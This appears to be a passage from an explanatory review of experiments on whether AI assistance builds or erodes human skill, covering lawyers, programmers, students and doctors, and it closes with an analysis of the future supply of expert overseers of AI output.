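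Drafts by lawyers with the AI tool scored 0.34 standard deviations higher at 10 days (about ten percentile points) and 0.38 higher at 90 days. Juniors, with less than seven years' experience, improved most. In the review without AI, seniors who had used the tool for three months scored 0.45 standard deviations higher than seniors who had not. Juniors showed no average gain. Google Research's *Does better work always mean better workers?* adds that juniors who had used AI had more high scores and more low scores. Autor calls AI "a performance equalizer, but a skill-disequalizer" (quoted in Lichtenberg, 2026, *The economist behind the ‘China shock’ tackles Gen Z’s AI paradox*).

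On average, the juniors with AI reviewed the draft about as well as juniors who had worked for three months in the traditional way, so the experiment found no erosion. Both groups may have improved a lot or hardly at all, so the result doesn't show whether the juniors with AI stopped learning. An earlier review would have shown how much each group improved. The plan registered in *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers* (Autor, 2025) included one, but the final experiment had a review only at the end.

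The study was also small, and only 91 participants completed the review, though the plan allowed for up to 350. Dropout rates were similar (29 of the 43 lawyers without AI finished, as did 62 of the 90 with it), but different kinds of lawyers may have left each group. Only 24 of those who finished were juniors, and just seven of these had worked without AI. With groups this small, a simple comparison of lawyers with and without AI has a margin of error of about 0.9 standard deviations for juniors and 0.5 for seniors. Statistical adjustments may have made the researchers' estimates more precise, but the true effect on juniors could still easily be a gain as large as the seniors' or an equally large loss. The difference between juniors and seniors could also be due to chance.

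Extra review time may explain part of the seniors' gain. The lawyers had four hours for the final draft and the review together, so if the tool sped up drafting, its users had longer to review. Google conducted and paid for the study, and six of the seven authors work there, though the blind grading limits how much this could have influenced the scores.

The review tested whether lawyers could recognise errors in a draft full of them, but not whether they would keep looking after months of mostly good drafts, when complacency should be worst. A lawyer could get better at recognising errors and still miss more of them at work.

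### Developers learning a new library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested some of the skills people need to check code. They recruited 52 programmers, most with at least four years' experience, who had never used Trio, a Python library for running several tasks at once. The programmers had up to 35 minutes for two short exercises. Half could consult a GPT-4o chat assistant, which could write complete solutions. Everyone then took a quiz without AI on finding bugs, reading code and understanding Trio's concepts.

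The programmers who had used AI scored about 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for the others (p = 0.010), and were not significantly faster at the exercises. The gap was largest on questions about finding bugs. Shen and Tamkin suggest that this is because people without AI had more practice at it. They ran into a median of three errors during the exercises and had to resolve them on their own, while people with AI ran into a median of one.

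The researchers then watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had used the assistant:

| How people used the AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
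| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The 12 people in the bottom three rows averaged 69%, about the same as the programmers without AI. Asking for explanations may have protected their learning, but people chose their own approach, and better or more curious programmers may be more likely to ask about concepts. Similarly, the people with the lowest score may not have learned to check because they had the AI do it, or they may have asked for more help because they were already struggling.

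Participants in the study spent about an hour with one library and took the quiz immediately afterwards. A professional who needed Trio for work would have more reason and more time to learn it. But a current coding agent would leave even less for the programmer to do, so Shen and Tamkin expect it to reduce learning more than their chat assistant did.

### Performance after AI is taken away

Most other studies measure how well people do a task by themselves after doing similar tasks with AI. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three such trials with 1,222 people recruited online. In each trial, some participants could get answers from GPT-5 for roughly ten minutes, then lost access and had to answer three more questions alone. The other participants worked without AI throughout. Anyone could skip a question, and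 the researchers used skipping as a measure of giving up.

| Trial | Correct after AI | Correct without AI throughout | Skipped after AI | Skipped without AI throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first trial | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second trial | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first trial probably exaggerates the harm. The researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but those with AI could pass this test by copying its answers. They excluded 43 people from the group without AI and only six from the group with it, so more weak participants remained in the AI group. In the second trial, they screened people before anyone had AI. The gap in correct answers shrank from 17 percentage points to 6, and the difference in skipping could have been due to chance.

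Ten minutes is too short for adults to forget fractions. More likely, the people who had AI missed the practice that the others got, or found it discouraging to go back to working by hand. They had little reason to persevere, since their pay did not depend on their answers. The researchers tested everyone immediately, so nobody knows whether the effect would have lasted until the next day.

As in the programming study, the way people used AI seemed to matter. In the second trial, people who said they had mainly asked for answers later got 65% right, and those who had asked for hints got 76%, close to the 77% of the group without AI. But people who had the assistant and said they never used it got 89%. The assistant is unlikely to have taught them anything, so they were probably better at fractions or more motivated to begin with. People who asked for hints may also have started out different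 from those who asked for answers.

In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and Fu (2026) made AI help with logic puzzles cheaper for some people than for others, and people requested more of it when it was cheaper. Those who requested help did worse once it was gone, and predictions based on their assisted scores overestimated how well they would do. An employer who picks overseers by the quality of their AI-assisted work could overestimate their unassisted skill in the same way.

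Bastani and colleagues ran a larger experiment in schools, with nearly 1,000 pupils. According to *When AI performs, what remains?*, an unrestricted GPT-4 tutor raised pupils' grades on mathematics practice by 48% but lowered their results on a later exam without AI by 17%, compared with those of pupils who never had the tutor. Liu, Christian and colleagues note that another tutor in the experiment, designed to support pupils' own work, reduced the harm.

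#### Experienced doctors

Experts could lose a skill they already have, whereas pupils and programmers learning a new library are still acquiring one. Scientific American describes a 2025 study in which Budzyń and colleagues looked at Polish doctors who had each performed at least 2,000 colonoscopies. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a type of precancerous growth, in 28.4% of colonoscopies in the three months before they had an AI system that flags adenomas. In the three months after its introduction, they found at least one in only 22.4% of the colonoscopies they performed without it.

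How well doctors find adenomas without AI is a close proxy for how well they can oversee it, because a doctor who can't spot an adenoma alone won't catch one that the AI misses. The doctors may have lost some of their ability to see adenomas, or they may have come to expect the AI to flag them and searched less carefully without it. Practice might help in the first case, and reminding doctors that the AI is off might help in the second.

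However, the study was observational. It compared two periods, and the patients or the doctors' workload may also have changed between them. Without a group of similar doctors who never had the AI, it is hard to tell how much of the fall the AI caused. A drop of about a fifth within months is worrying, but a randomised trial might find a much smaller effect.

### Evidence that AI can build skill

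In some experiments, people kept part of what they had gained with AI. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a trial by Contractor and Reyes in which 211 people took supervised tests. Access to an AI assistant raised later unaided scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. People who had used the assistant to explain concepts gained most. Those who had used it to write text did not keep their gains once they no longer had access to it.

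In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), less educated participants who had used AI did modestly better on a follow-up exercise without it than those who had not. More educated participants gained only 0.071 standard deviations, which could be chance, and neither group did worse. But the exercise came immediately after the main task and did not test the same skills on a new task, so the researchers describe the gains as carrying over and don't claim that anyone learned a lasting skill.

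In the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, the law professor Daniel Schwarcz discusses an experiment in which law students who used AI early on did better later, even without it. The material was unfamiliar to the students, so AI may have helped them understand it without improving their legal reasoning in general. According to Midwest Frontier AI, Schwarcz and colleagues also warn that long-term use may erode skills, particularly if new lawyers never learn "to sit with a hard question".

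One explanation for the mixed results is that AI helps people learn when it explains and hinders them when it does the work. The patterns of use in three of these studies fit this explanation, but the participants chose how to use the AI, so the evidence is weaker than in studies that assign people to different kinds of help. In Bastani's experiment, which did assign them, the supportive tutor was less harmful than the unrestricted one. In the two trials described earlier, a structured prompting framework helped engineering students learn, but brief guidance did not help people learning Esperanto, so telling people to use AI thoughtfully may not be enough.

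Prior knowledge may also matter. A senior patent lawyer can compare each AI suggestion with what they would have written and learn from the difference. A junior may not know which version is better. If seniors really did gain more in the patent experiment, this would explain why. It would also fit Shen and Tamkin's account of the BCG consultants, who did not keep the data science abilities ChatGPT gave them once they worked without it.

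### The future supply of overseers

These studies have led to a worry about who will check AI's work in 20 years. Harvard Law School Center on the Legal Profession's *The training crisis*, an essay by Anthea Roberts and David Wilkins, argues that AI targets the very work that has trained junior lawyers. A Brookings essay makes a similar point about a whole generation losing the conditions in which people build expertise. The argument has six premises:

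| Premise | Direct evidence |
|---|---|
| 1. Overseers need domain expertise to catch AI errors | Yes, though experts also miss many |
| 2. People acquire this expertise largely by doing routine work themselves | **Lacking**; short experiments give indirect support |
| 3. AI will take over most of this routine work | **Lacking**; AI already does part of it |
| 4. Beginners who work with AI become worse judges of its output than they would have been otherwise | **Lacking**; the one direct test, with 24 juniors, found no average difference |
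| 5. Employers and schools will not replace the lost practice | **Lacking** |
| 6. AI will still need expert overseers when today's experts retire | **Lacking** |

If all six are true, the number of competent overseers will fall while people still need them. If experts also lose skills they already have, as the Polish doctors may have, the shortage will begin before they retire.

The first premise has the best support, though it is weak where software can check the work.

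The second and fourth premises depend on whether people can learn to judge work without producing it. The programmers in Shen and Tamkin's study seem to have learned from their own errors, which suggests that doing the work matters. But a junior lawyer might review ten AI-drafted patents in the time it once took to write one. If a senior colleague points out what the junior missed, this could be better training than drafting. Without that feedback, the junior may get used to approving drafts. Nobody has followed beginners long enough to find out.

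The fifth premise is partly a matter of choice. Employers could set aside some work for juniors to do without AI, or regularly test them on AI drafts with planted errors, much as airlines make pilots practise emergencies in simulators. But such training can be expensive, as Bainbridge warned, and a firm that pays for it may lose its juniors to a competitor that did not. Roberts and Wilkins think everyone in the legal market is already using up the supply of trained people that the profession depends on.

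The sixth premise is a forecast about AI, and it matters because a shortage of overseers would develop slowly. Suppose a profession has 1,000 competent overseers, of whom 3% retire each year, and trains 30 new ones to replace them. If it starts training only 15 a year, it will still have about 870 after ten years and 770 after 20. Models change much faster than this. By the time the shortage is serious, they might need no expert checking, or they might produce so much more work that even 1,000 overseers would be far too few. The decline would also be easy to miss, because the seniors who catch most of the errors would be the last to leave. Reversing it would take as long as training a new generation.
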